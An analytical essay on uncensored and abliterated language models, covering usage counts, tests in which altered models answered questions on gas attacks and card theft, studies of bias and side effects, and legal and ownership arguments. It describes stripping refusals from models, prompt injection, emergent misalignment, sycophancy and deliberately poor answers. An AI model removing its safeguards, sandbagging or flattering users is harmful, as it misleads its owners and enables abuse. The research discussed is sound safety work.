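Fiction and roleplay account for fewer projects than their reputation suggests. 10a Labs counted 76 applications for sexual roleplay and 16 for sexual storytelling, mostly small personal projects with few GitHub stars. GitHub is a poor place to look for this use, though, because a novelist who wants help with a violent chapter can use a model in Ollama and has no reason to publish code.

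Security testing is a more visible use. The study found 257 cybersecurity tools, and the same program can often test the owner's network or attack someone else's. The start-up Abliteration AI sells models with their refusals removed. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) reports that these models help security teams but create new risks of misuse. GitHub similarly defends hosting code that could be used to build malware. The Irish Times reports that GitHub told the Financial Times such code has "educational value", though GitHub bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks.

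Researchers use uncensored models too. Abliteration grew out of academic work on how models represent refusal internally, and Sokhansanj ran 20 altered models to measure what they would answer.

Some projects are clearly meant for abuse. 10a Labs describes one GitHub user who published a hacking assistant and a malware generator, both built on an older Dolphin model that the user had not altered further. The criminal purpose came from the instructions and the interface, which fits the argument by Teknium and colleagues that what a model can do depends on the system built around it. But the model follows such instructions because its refusals were removed.

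The Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested what altered models would produce. According to The Irish Times, a version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading a poisonous gas in a crowded indoor space, wrote code for stealing credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. The newspaper's own staff removed the safeguards from a Llama model in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The tests show that someone with little skill can get these answers, but not how many people ask for them or whether the technical answers would work.

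### What "25% explicitly malicious" rests on

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as "explicitly malicious", meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, generating malware, or content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It had no category for harmless applications, so a tool for drafting crime novels could be classed as ambiguous at best.

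The last part of the definition is very broad. 10a Labs counted 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 dedicated malware generators. Even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 must be something else. Some may be fraud tools, but others could be chatbots or erotic writing programs that exploit the absence of safeguards by producing what other models won't. If many are like these, 25% could substantially overstate the share built to hurt anyone.

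A language model classified the applications in a single pass. 10a Labs acknowledges that no person checked the results against correct answers and that it did not measure the error rate. GPT-5's close agreement with Sokhansanj does not show that these classifications are accurate, because he asked it whether a reply complied with a request, which is easier to judge than what a programmer intended. The other 75% should be read with the same caution. 10a Labs says that all these developers deliberately chose an unrestricted model, but an application qualified if it merely recommended one, and some developers may have listed Dolphin because it was popular and easy to install.

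### Why nobody can count private users

Even a perfect classification of published applications would miss the people who use uncensored models at home. When someone downloads Dolphin and chats with it offline, no company can count the conversations. 10a Labs examined only public GitHub projects, and it lists private code and several other websites among its omissions. Hobbyists who publish nothing don't appear in that data, and competent criminals have good reason to stay out of it, so it is unclear whether the true share of malicious use is higher or lower than 25%.

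Download counts cannot show how many people use these models. Hugging Face does not publish the number of people who download a model, and Sokhansanj points out that one person who runs a model on a series of rented computers may download it again each time. A single download can also serve everyone in a household or every customer of a business. His total of 43.1 million downloads leaves out 837 repositories for which he had no figures. For comparison, one ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

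Hosted services might show more clearly how people use uncensored models, since their operators can see what customers ask. But when Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models, in October 2025, he found one uncensored model among 529. Companies such as Venice.ai and Abliteration AI sell access to uncensored models, but their customers may differ from people who run one at home so that no company can see what they type.

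## Whether a model without its developer's limits is neutral

Many people who choose an uncensored model expect more than fewer refusals. They expect the developer's point of view to go as well, and labels such as "neutral alignment", which Nous Research uses for its Hermes models, encourage them. People use the word "neutral" in at least three ways:

- A refusal-free model answers every request.
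- An impartial model favours no political or moral side.
- An owner-reflecting model does what its owner wishes and adds nothing from its makers.

A model can be refusal-free without being impartial or reflecting its owner's views. It might answer every question about abortion but always argue for the same side, whatever its owner thinks. Impartiality can also conflict with reflecting the owner, because an owner who wants a speechwriter for one party wants a partisan model. Supporters of owner sovereignty need a model that reflects its owner's views. Removing refusals doesn't by itself produce one, and attempts to remove them often succeed only partly.

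Neutrality is hard to define and harder to achieve. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral, but that a model can be more or less neutral. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes that an answer is neutral if people who disagree with each other both approve of it, which researchers can check with surveys. In July 2025, the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, although there was no settled test for neutrality.

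Supporters have a good argument that developer limits aren't impartial. According to *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), the usual training goals carry moral assumptions that match left-leaning or liberal principles, which is close to Hartford's complaint about ChatGPT. But this doesn't show that a model without refusals would be impartial. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a study of one model, concludes that such training leaves partisan structure intact beneath a neutral surface. If so, removing that surface may expose a different bias.

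### A model that discusses Tiananmen and keeps its politics

In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's legislature, tested this directly with two open-weight models, one from the American company Nvidia and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and an abliterated copy of each. The models answered yes or no to 22 pairs of opposed statements, most of them about Taiwan's status and three about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Ko ran the test in English, in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the simplified ones used in mainland China.

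The original Qwen model refused 23 of the 27 times Ko asked open questions about 1989, while the abliterated copy never refused. The original also agreed about equally often with the statement that the army fired on civilians and with its denial, while the copy clearly favoured the true statement. Removing refusals made the model more truthful on this subject. But the copy still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China 77% of the time in traditional characters, 98% in simplified characters and 80% in English, and it still used Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 as if they were its own.

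Abliteration barely changed the Nvidia model's leaning. It made the model more likely to agree with statements on both sides, but the choice of characters mattered far more. When asked in Chinese whether they supported Taiwan's independence, the original and the abliterated copy gave the same evasive reply in eight of their twelve combined answers, saying they were language models trained by Nvidia researchers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found similar evasions in Chinese-developed models, which often responded to political questions in Chinese by referring the user to official channels. A count of refusals would miss many of these replies.

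The usual edit targets whatever inside the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the people who make the edit test it on such requests, so there is no particular reason to expect it to change a model's view about Taiwan. That view may come from ordinary training text. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found Beijing's political vocabulary 3.7 times as often in simplified-character pages that mention Taiwan as in traditional-character ones, although neither model was trained on that collection.

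Ko tested only two pairs of models, all heavily compressed, and scored them against the Taiwanese government's constitutional position. Ko acknowledges these limits and shows that calling the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" instead of "Taiwan" moved every model towards Taipei's position. The scores therefore don't measure distance from a neutral midpoint, but they do show that a model can keep its political leanings after losing its refusals.

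### Obedience and defaults

An uncensored model's obedience also comes from training, since a base model mostly continues text. To train Dolphin 3.0, Cognitive Computations used example collections from Microsoft and others, generated more examples with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and filtered the results with another group's reward model, a program that scores answers. Outsiders' judgements about what makes a good answer therefore shaped Dolphin, which its makers call an extension of the owner's will.

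A model isn't blank before safety training, either. *MLLMEraser* (2025) describes a Qwen base model that refused sensitive requests without any such training. To obey, a model must also recognise which text counts as an order. Mistakes about this make prompt injection possible, where instructions hidden in a document or web page take over the model.

Even a perfectly obedient model has to decide things its owner never mentioned. If an owner types, "Summarise this letter from my landlord," the model has to choose a length and a tone. It also has to choose whether to point out that one of the landlord's demands looks unlawful, and leaving the warning out is still a choice.

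Cognitive Computations is right to warn against leaving Dolphin's system prompt unset, but no system prompt covers everything. The standard one on the model card, "You are Dolphin, a helpful AI assistant", gives the model almost no guidance about the landlord's letter.

A model's defaults come partly from its original developer, partly from whoever altered it, and partly from accident. Hermes 3, for example, played a frightened amnesiac when its system prompt was blank, which nobody at Nous Research seems to have planned. Defaults can also shift during use. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that a model's usual assistant character is somewhat fragile and can drift in some kinds of ordinary conversation.

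Therefore, no model can be literally owner-reflecting. An owner can at most ask for defaults that they would accept if they knew about them, so it matters whether removing refusals changes the defaults.

### Fafuła's 21,600 stock calls

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, by the independent researcher Fafuła (2026), is the most direct test so far. He wanted a task that no model would refuse, so that any difference between an original model and its altered copy would be a side effect of the alteration. He chose weekly predictions for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, from March to July 2026.

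Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read the same reports from AI analysts and the same debate between AI experts, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the coming weeks. It also had to give its confidence from 0 to 1 and write a one-sentence "confession", Fafuła's term, arguing against its own decision. Fafuła used Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, each with an abliterated copy by huihui-ai, the account whose models others often repackage. Every model made each prediction five times, for 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all, and the originals never refused.

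| Change from original to altered copy | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of confession | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Length of confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

The rise in optimism is the best-supported result. Fafuła had predicted it in writing before collecting the data. It appeared for both large and medium-sized companies, and in weeks when the market fell as well as when it rose. The Polish market's gain of about 15% over the period can't explain the gap, since the original and the altered copy were given identical evidence. The altered copies were no better at investing, and none of the four models beat simply holding the market.

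Fafuła's central finding, that confidence shifted in opposite directions in the two model families, is weaker than it first appears, because Gemma's average fell by less than one hundredth. A clearer sign of change is that the share of Gemma's answers with a confidence of 0.60 or lower grew from 16% to 30%, though he chose that threshold after seeing the data. Almost no answers from any model met the threshold he had registered in advance. He attributes the difference between the families to the original models, because one account, huihui-ai, altered both. However, huihui-ai has not fully published its procedure, so the two edits may have differed too.

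He also didn't finalize his list of doubt words before the run, though he had promised to, and he reports that result as exploratory. When he added words such as "although" and "despite" to the list, Gemma's altered copy came out slightly more doubtful than the original.

Fafuła's study is a single-author draft that covers one task in Polish, with one persona and altered models from a single source. He says the optimism could be part of a wider shift towards positive or agreeable answers, which would need a test outside finance. Ko's Nvidia model may have shifted in the same way, since it said yes more often to both sides after abliteration, but the Qwen model in that study agreed less often with Beijing's statements. There is good evidence that removing refusals changed how Fafuła's two models predicted stocks, but much less evidence for a general rule about uncensored models.

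### Other side effects

Altered models usually keep most of their ability. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that the average scores of 42 altered models on five ability tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. The closeness score used to select the models did not predict the loss.

Results on moral judgement vary by model family. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), suppressing refusal cut a Llama model's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to about 60%, while an OLMo and a Qwen model changed no more than they did after random edits. The Llama test had only 48 items, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But part of the drop appeared with the edit at half strength, when the model still refused 90% of the time, so checking only for refusals would have shown little change.

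Some side effects of suppressing a model's refusals may be welcome. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models could detect a concept that researchers had planted in their internal activity. Suppressing refusal improved detection in all five models, by as much as 58 percentage points in one Gemma model, though the average gain in an OLMo model was negligible.

There is less evidence on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering the user. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) changed how sycophantic models were and found little consistent effect on their refusals, which suggests that the two are partly separate. It did not test whether removing refusals makes a model flatter its owner more. Sycophancy is also difficult to isolate. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), an edit aimed at sycophancy reduced agreement in general, including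 with some correct statements.

Retraining carries a different risk, called emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Emergent Mirage* that models earlier researchers had trained to write insecure code also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. They reproduced this by training a model on reckless financial advice, after which it gave more harmful answers to harmless questions. A small amount of good advice seemed to reverse the damage quickly, but that effect largely disappeared once they made the good and bad answers equally long. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than others had claimed.

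Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, came closer to what makers of uncensored models do. They trained two models to stop refusing requests on one topic and measured refusals on others. When they removed refusals on a broad "safety" topic from a Mistral model, its refusal rate on cybersecurity requests fell from 67% to 10%, and its rate on questions that test for bias fell from 96.5% to 39.5%. Adding examples of refusals they wanted to keep restored the cybersecurity rate but raised the rate on bias questions only to 56.5%.

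They call this emergent misalignment, but it differs from what Rao and colleagues measured. The result would please an owner who wants no refusals, but not one who wants only one topic unlocked, such as a security tester whose children use the same computer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment score hides which behaviours have changed and can make lost ability look like a change in conduct. None of this shows that Dolphin or Hermes is malicious, because leaving refusals out of the training examples differs from training a model on insecure code or reckless advice.

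### What an owner needs to know

Supporters can reply that the owner chose the altered model and can correct whatever they dislike. Ko's results partly support this. A four-sentence system prompt setting out Taiwan's status and how to treat Beijing's claims made the altered Qwen model side almost entirely with Taipei in all three versions of the questions. Its answers about 1989, which the prompt didn't mention, improved too. Ko notes that the prompt supplied the facts being tested, and that a prompt asserting the opposite would presumably have worked as well. If so, the owner has a great deal of control over the model's answers on this subject.

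But people who choose to remove a model's refusals don't necessarily choose everything that changes with them. People who downloaded the altered Gemma model wanted fewer refusals and had no reason to expect more optimistic stock predictions. They could correct the optimism only if they noticed it, and a change of this size is hard to notice. If the original predicts a rise about half the time, an owner would need roughly 260 independent predictions from each version to have a good chance of detecting a 12-point shift, and about 700 for a 7-point shift. An owner's satisfaction with a model is also a poor guide to whether it is biased. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people trusted agreeable models more and rated them as less biased.

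Supporters can answer that owners know just as little about unaltered models. Nobody asked them how optimistic the original Gemma should be, and Fafuła doesn't claim that its level of optimism was correct. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the developer's version as neutral. Owners of local models can also keep both versions and compare their answers to the same questions, whereas a hosted model may change without notice.

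A reasonable standard for saying that a model does what its owner wants is that the owner knows how it behaves by default in the matters where they rely on it, and can actually change that behaviour with instructions. Requiring the owner to know all its tendencies would be too strict, because no model would pass. If downloading the model were enough, even a hidden behaviour planted by a stranger would count as the owner's wish. Someone who uses a model to write ghost stories can meet the standard by reading a few of them, but someone who lets it manage their savings would need to test it much more thoroughly, or at least know that an "abliterated" model may differ from the original in more than how often it refuses.

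Even the owner's instructions may not reach the model as written. The altered Gemma model came with an outdated template, the file that formats the system prompt and messages for the model. In Fafuła's first run, this template garbled the system prompt. He found the fault by checking the exact text that reached the model, then discarded that model's results and ran it again with the correct template. The model had still produced predictions with the garbled prompt, so an owner at home could easily have missed the problem.

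## Knives, printing presses and computers: the ownership analogies

Supporters of owner sovereignty usually argue that a model is the owner's tool by comparing it to things people already own and control. Hartford compares it to household objects, Weidmann to a search engine, and backers of new "right to compute" laws to the printing press and the personal computer. Some of these comparisons support only a right to alter the model or a limit on what governments may ban, though they look like arguments for obedience.

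### Toasters, knives and cars

Hartford uses the examples of a toaster and a knife to argue that a tool shouldn't judge its owner's purposes and that its user is responsible for the result. Both points are plausible for a knife, largely because the knife contributes so little. Someone carving a chair leg has to know the shape, choose the wood and keep a steady hand. Someone planning a stabbing also supplies everything except the sharp edge. A manufacturer who wanted to prevent stabbings could only make knives that cut badly for everyone.

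A language model can also supply the plan and the skill. Suppose a man who writes poor English wants to defraud pensioners. He can ask a model for a convincing fake letter from a bank, a list of questions a worried customer might ask, and a calm answer to each. He chooses the aim and sends the letters, but the model does work that once took experience or an accomplice. He is still mostly to blame. But a knife maker can't build a refusal into a blade, while a developer can train a model to decline to write the fake bank letter and still help with ordinary letters.

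Developers can't always tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes their complaint that utopians and pessimists alike treat it as "akin to a separate species". They argue that whether an output does harm often depends on facts the model lacks. An honest shop and a gang of fraudsters might want the same persuasive email, so a developer can't block it for the gang without also blocking it for the shop. This is a strong objection to refusing ambiguous requests, but it has less force when the purpose is clear, as when someone asks for a letter to frighten a named witness out of testifying.

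*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan himself seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. People don't leave decisions to simple tools, so how closely a model resembles one depends on the request. A writer who asks it to correct spelling has already done the thinking, but an owner who lets it decide whom to email and what to promise them has handed over most of the judgement.

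Hartford's car is an awkward example for another reason: ownership is compatible with strict public control. Car owners need a licence to drive on public roads, and governments set standards that new cars must meet. In the United States, civilians generally cannot buy a machine gun made after 1986. But these rules mostly bind people. Police fine speeding drivers, while the car itself usually doesn't stop them from speeding, and a rifle fires whatever its owner's reasons. Gun control is a precedent for licensing or banning certain models, but a poor one for training them to judge their owners' requests.

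According to the GNU Project's *Essays and Articles*, software differs from chairs, sandwiches and gasoline because people can copy and change it much more easily. The GNU Project, which campaigns for users' control over software, sees this as a reason to give them more freedom. The ease of copying is also a reason to doubt Hartford's comparison, because sharpening a knife affects only that knife, while strangers can copy an altered model as often as they like.

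### Printing presses and search engines

Comparing a model to a printing press or a search engine moves the argument from property to speech and inquiry, where liberal governments have the least authority. In *Right to compute explained*, Barkley and Chinault place computing power in a line of tools from the printing press to the personal computer, and credit progress to people's freedom to experiment without the state's permission. Both work for the Abundance Institute, an American group that lobbies for right-to-compute laws. Weidmann's comparison to a search engine supports a similar point about reading, since people who look something up don't owe anyone a reason.

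How well these analogies fit depends on what the model does. If a user asks how a virus spreads, the model passes on information that other people have published, much as a search engine does, except that a search engine leads to pages the reader can check, while a model may invent its answer. If a user asks for a short story or a letter to the council, the model writes something new. It is then closer to a ghostwriter than to a printing press, which only reproduces what an author has written. A model connected to an email account or a command line can also act. A command to delete a customer database consists of text, but sending it isn't an exercise of free expression, just as cutting a cable isn't.

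American courts dealt with some of these questions before chatbots existed. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home, which is close to Hartford's position. The Court later allowed states to punish the possession of child sexual abuse material. Instructions can also lose protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, which a model's developer is unlikely to do.

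Courts have given less guidance on whether a model's output is speech. A mother who blamed a chatbot for her teenage son's suicide sued its maker in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In a May 2025 ruling that does not bind other courts, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage of the case, that the chatbot's output was speech. She did let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

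Lawyers could argue that a model's output is the developer's speech, the user's, or nobody's. If it is the developer's speech, because the developer shaped it in training, a government would struggle to order the developer to add or remove refusals. If it is the user's speech, because the user wrote the prompt and adopts the result, a ban on uncensored models would restrict the user's expression. If it is nobody's, the user may still have a right to read it, as with an anonymous pamphlet. These arguments restrain only governments. The First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, so an owner whose model refuses to write a love scene has no free-speech claim against Google.

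### Computers that run every program

The comparison with a general-purpose computer is the most carefully argued. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' conference, the novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) explained why rules that work for most machines fail for computers.

Doctorow began by noting that bank robbers use wheels to escape, but nobody asks lawmakers to redesign the wheel, because nobody knows how to make one that works for honest people and fails for robbers. Lawmakers can ban hands-free phones in cars, however, because a car without one is still a car. They therefore treat complicated machines as sets of features that they can remove one by one, and Doctorow thinks this usually works.

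He argues that it fails for computers because the same hardware runs whatever program someone loads. Engineers don't know how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the one a government or company dislikes. The closest they can get is a complete computer with extra software that blocks the forbidden program against the owner's wishes. The owner can't see or stop what that software does. He says a product sold as an "appliance" is "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". The PlayStation 4 that ran a language model is an example of such a product.

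A theorem from the 1950s supports him by showing that no checker can always tell from a program's code how the program will behave. A blocker can recognise a particular file, but people can rewrite the file so that it looks different and does the same thing.

Doctorow expected disputes far more serious than those over copied music. He mentioned files for converting rifles to automatic fire, software that changes what a radio can transmit, and home gene sequencing, and he admitted that some programs would "freak me out". He still thought that bans would fail and that trying to enforce them would put spyware on people's machines. Singularity Weblog's *Copyright Was Just The Beginning* quotes a summary of the talk that calls for ways to reduce the harm of general-purpose computing "without recourse to spyware".

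His argument works well against a law that bans running uncensored models at home. To enforce it, a government would need software on every computer to search for forbidden weights, and changing the weights slightly would defeat a search for known files.

A trained refusal is different because it is part of one program and doesn't restrict the rest of the computer. A laptop with a cautious Llama model on it can also run Dolphin or a chess program. The refusal doesn't monitor other software, report to Meta or stop the owner from deleting the model. Doctorow wanted assurance that his devices were not designed to "keep secrets from me" or to stop him from ending processes that worked against his interests. An ordinary refusal meets that standard because it appears on the screen in plain words, but a model trained to give deliberately poor answers while presenting them as its best would not.

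A supporter could apply the argument to the model instead and say that nobody knows how to train one that helps everyone except criminals. Some evidence supports this. Hosted models' safeguards hindered Hugging Face's staff after the July attack, and the results of Mushtaq and colleagues suggest that a limit isn't a separate part that someone can add or remove as easily as a car phone.

A computer can run any program, but a model can explain only what it has learned or can work out. WXXI News reports early research in which removing material about biological weapons from the training data made a model give harmful information less often. A model that never learned how to make a toxin doesn't need spyware to stop it from explaining how. Models therefore fall somewhere between Doctorow's wheel and his car. Persuasive writing is close to the wheel, since the same skill serves honest and dishonest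 people, while detailed knowledge of weapons is more like the car phone.

### Stallman on who controls a program

Doctorow asks who controls the machine, while Richard Stallman, who launched the free software movement in 1983, is more concerned with who controls the program. In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, Stallman argues that users should control the software they use and that nonfree programs give developers a power over users "that no one should have". The movement calls a program free if its users may run it for any purpose, study and change it, and share copies, including altered ones.

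The free software movement's position sounds like owner sovereignty. The freedom to run a program for any purpose rules out licences that list prohibited uses, such as Meta's for its Llama models. The movement can also answer people who tell an unhappy user to switch to another company's model with a line from the GNU Project's *Freedom or Power?*, "A choice of masters is not freedom."

However, Stallman's principle requires that users be free to change a program, not that the program do what they want from the start. A free word processor may lack a feature, but users who want it can add it or install a version that someone else has changed. A model that refuses requests can likewise satisfy the principle as long as people may remove the refusal and share the result, as Heretic's users do. His complaint applies fully to a closed model, which users cannot change. According to Slashdot's *RMS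 On Why Free Software Is More Important Now Than Ever Before*, he also warned that people lose control when someone else's server does their computing. On his view, a Llama model that refuses some requests on a user's own computer could well be preferable to a hosted model that refuses none.

Language models also fit his idea of control badly. Programmers study an ordinary program by reading its source code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. An owner can change a model without understanding what else has changed, as Fafuła found with his stock predictions.

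### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators have turned these arguments into bills. Montana's governor signed the first such law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press's *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives a right to "own and make use of technological tools" from two clauses of the state constitution, one on property and one on free expression. It therefore combines Hartford's argument with the printing press analogy. Any state or local government restriction on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". These resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so the act covers a home computer, a Llama model and very probably Heretic.

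The Act names some interests that count as compelling, without limiting the state to them. They include:

- preventing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes;
- stopping nuisances that data centres cause.

Federal law and intellectual property law still apply, so a developer could sue a Montanan who breaks the terms of a model's licence.

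The Act restrains only "government actions", so it does not cover limits set by developers, such as the refusals that Google trains into Gemma. The Act would help an owner if Montana tried to ban abliterated models, although the state could argue that a narrow ban meets the standard. A future legislature could also repeal the Act, since it is an ordinary statute.

One definition in the Act slightly favors developer limits. When a "critical" AI system controls a critical infrastructure facility, its operator must write a risk management policy. Legislators excluded chatbots from this category if they are covered by an acceptable use policy that prohibits unlawful content. An uncensored model without such a policy wouldn't be excluded, though this makes little difference to someone chatting at home. The final text contains no shutdown requirement, although the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute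 moves forward in other states* says it has one.

At least three other states have considered similar bills. New Hampshire's House passed HB 1124 in March 2026, but the Senate referred it for further study in May (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026), and it did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). The House had already killed a constitutional amendment on the subject, which would have been much harder to repeal than a statute. As of August 2026, a committee had approved Ohio's bill but the full House had not passed it (Ohio House, *House Bill 392*). South Carolina's bill was in committee early that year.

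Barkley and Chinault illustrate the purpose of these bills with a family that needs special approval from the state because its local AI system is too powerful. They stress that the right would not excuse crimes committed with a computer. Their example is close to that of a person running a model at home, but in it only the state threatens the family's freedom.

These bills also benefit developers. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, Ohio's bill as introduced would protect the lawful "use, development, deployment, or possession" of computational resources from restriction by state agencies and local governments. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, praises New Hampshire's bill for protecting developers and users. A rule ordering companies to release models without refusals would probably have to meet the same strict standard as a ban on home computers.

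Such laws could also make it harder for states to require refusals. WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026) describes another Ohio bill, HB 524, which would require developers and platforms to act to prevent AI from telling people how to hurt or kill themselves. If Ohio passed both bills, a company might argue that an agency could enforce HB 524 only by showing that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Protecting people from suicide would very likely count as a compelling interest. Either way, companies could still choose to train refusals into their models.

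### Employees, dogs and hired experts

A model behaves more like an employee than a toaster, because an employee takes instructions, brings skill to the job and can refuse. An employer may tell a bookkeeper which software to use but not to forge invoices. The law generally holds employers responsible for what employees do in the course of their work, so an owner who accepts this comparison can expect less obedience from the model than a knife analogy implies, and more liability for what it does.

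However, the bookkeeper refuses because of her own conscience, and because she could go to prison. A model can't go to prison, and its refusals came from a company. If a single staffing agency supplied half the country's bookkeepers and taught them all the same scruples, some of those scruples would be good, such as not forging invoices, but the agency would have great influence over how people did business. Weidmann objected to AI guardrails for much the same reason.

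A trained dog is property, but it comes with habits from its breeder and trainer. The owner can retrain it but can't discover its habits by looking at it, and the same is true of a downloaded model with unknown defaults. Dogs also show that disobedience can serve an owner. Trainers teach guide dogs to ignore a command to walk into traffic, and blind people want dogs that do this. The analogy supports refusals that protect the owner, if the owner would want them, but not refusals that protect the developer's reputation. It is little help in deciding whether a model should refuse to explain something, such as how to pick a lock, to protect strangers, because dogs can't explain things to their owners.

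A hired expert is the closest analogy when the model supplies both the plan and the skill. A client decides what she wants from a lawyer, but professional rules forbid the lawyer from helping her commit fraud. By this analogy, a model should refuse some requests even from its owner.

The comparison between a lawyer and a model has two problems. Professional bodies and courts enforce a lawyer's limits, and a lawyer who turns away honest clients for no good reason loses business. A developer writes its own rules and has little reason to care about excessive refusals when people download its model for free. A lawyer can also ask questions, check documents and meet the client, while a model usually has only the typed text.

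Supporters can add that people don't need an expert's permission to read a textbook. If a model gives its owner only the information a textbook would, an expert's duties don't seem to apply. Those duties seem more appropriate when the model works out a plan for its owner, finds the mistake in it and adapts it to the owner's equipment. The same model can do both in one conversation, so it is hard to choose one comparison for the model as a whole.

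### If a model could have moral standing

People who compare a model to a knife or a printing press assume that it is a thing without moral standing, meaning that it has no interests that matter for their own sake. Nobody has shown that current models have interests. But if some future model did, owning it would no longer settle how its owner may treat it. Slaveholders legally owned the people they enslaved, but they had no moral right to their obedience.

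Animals are an intermediate case. A farmer owns his cows, yet cruelty laws limit what he may do to them. The owner of a model with moral standing might similarly be free to keep it and give it work but not to mistreat it. Such a rule would limit how the owner treats the model, whereas most developer limits concern what the model will do for the owner. One limit can do both. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its hosted models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. If a downloadable model had this ability, supporters of owner sovereignty would have to decide whether its owner may remove it.

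Legislators can deny a model legal personhood without settling its moral status. According to WVXU, Ohio's HB 469 would establish that AI cannot be a person under state law, and therefore cannot be a spouse, a property holder or an employee. Its sponsor says he mainly wants to stop AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions.

If a model had moral standing, that wouldn't necessarily favour developers over owners. If editing out a model's refusals would wrong it, training it to refuse might have wronged it too, because nobody asked for its consent in either case.

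## Locks on devices people own: copy protection, repair and safety controls

Manufacturers have built software locks into things people own for decades. Some locks protect the manufacturer's business, such as the chip that makes a printer reject another company's toner. Others protect other people, such as the software that slows a diesel truck when its exhaust treatment fails. American owners have gradually won the right to break many locks of the first kind, but breaking the second kind can still be an offence. The case for owner sovereignty therefore depends partly on whether a model's trained refusal is more like the toner chip or the exhaust software.

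### The American ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, generally makes it unlawful to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It is best known for protecting films and music, but the software in a tractor or an ice cream machine is also copyrighted. Manufacturers can therefore use the law against an owner who bypasses a digital lock to repair the machine, even if the owner copies nothing.

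The Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses for three years at a time, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the U.S. Copyright Office. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), petitioners must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses during those three years. An exemption lapses if nobody petitions to renew it. This happened to a 2021 exemption that let disabled players use alternative controllers with locked video games, although the Copyright Office had recommended that Congress make it permanent.

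Other exemptions have lasted. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the current ones. They let owners install unapproved apps on a phone or smart television, use another company's material in a 3D printer, and diagnose, repair or modify a car or tractor. For most household devices, the exemption covers repair but not modification.

These exemptions cover only the act of breaking a lock. Section 1201 separately bans making and selling tools to do so, and the Librarian cannot lift that ban. A farmer may be allowed to unlock her tractor and still find that no company can sell her a tool for it without legal risk.

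For the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office announced in October 2026 that it had reviewed 43 renewal petitions and intended to recommend keeping every existing exemption except one (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Opponents contested that one, which covers repairing medical devices, so its supporters must make their case again. DOTmed, a trade publication for medical equipment, notes that it will otherwise expire in October 2027.

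### The 2024 decision on AI research

In the previous round, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption to let researchers get past the safeguards on AI models and study the models' biases. Others widened the request to cover research on any harmful output. The Register recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian agreed in October 2024. The Register's main reason was that section 1201 probably doesn't forbid such research, which is helpful to people who alter models.

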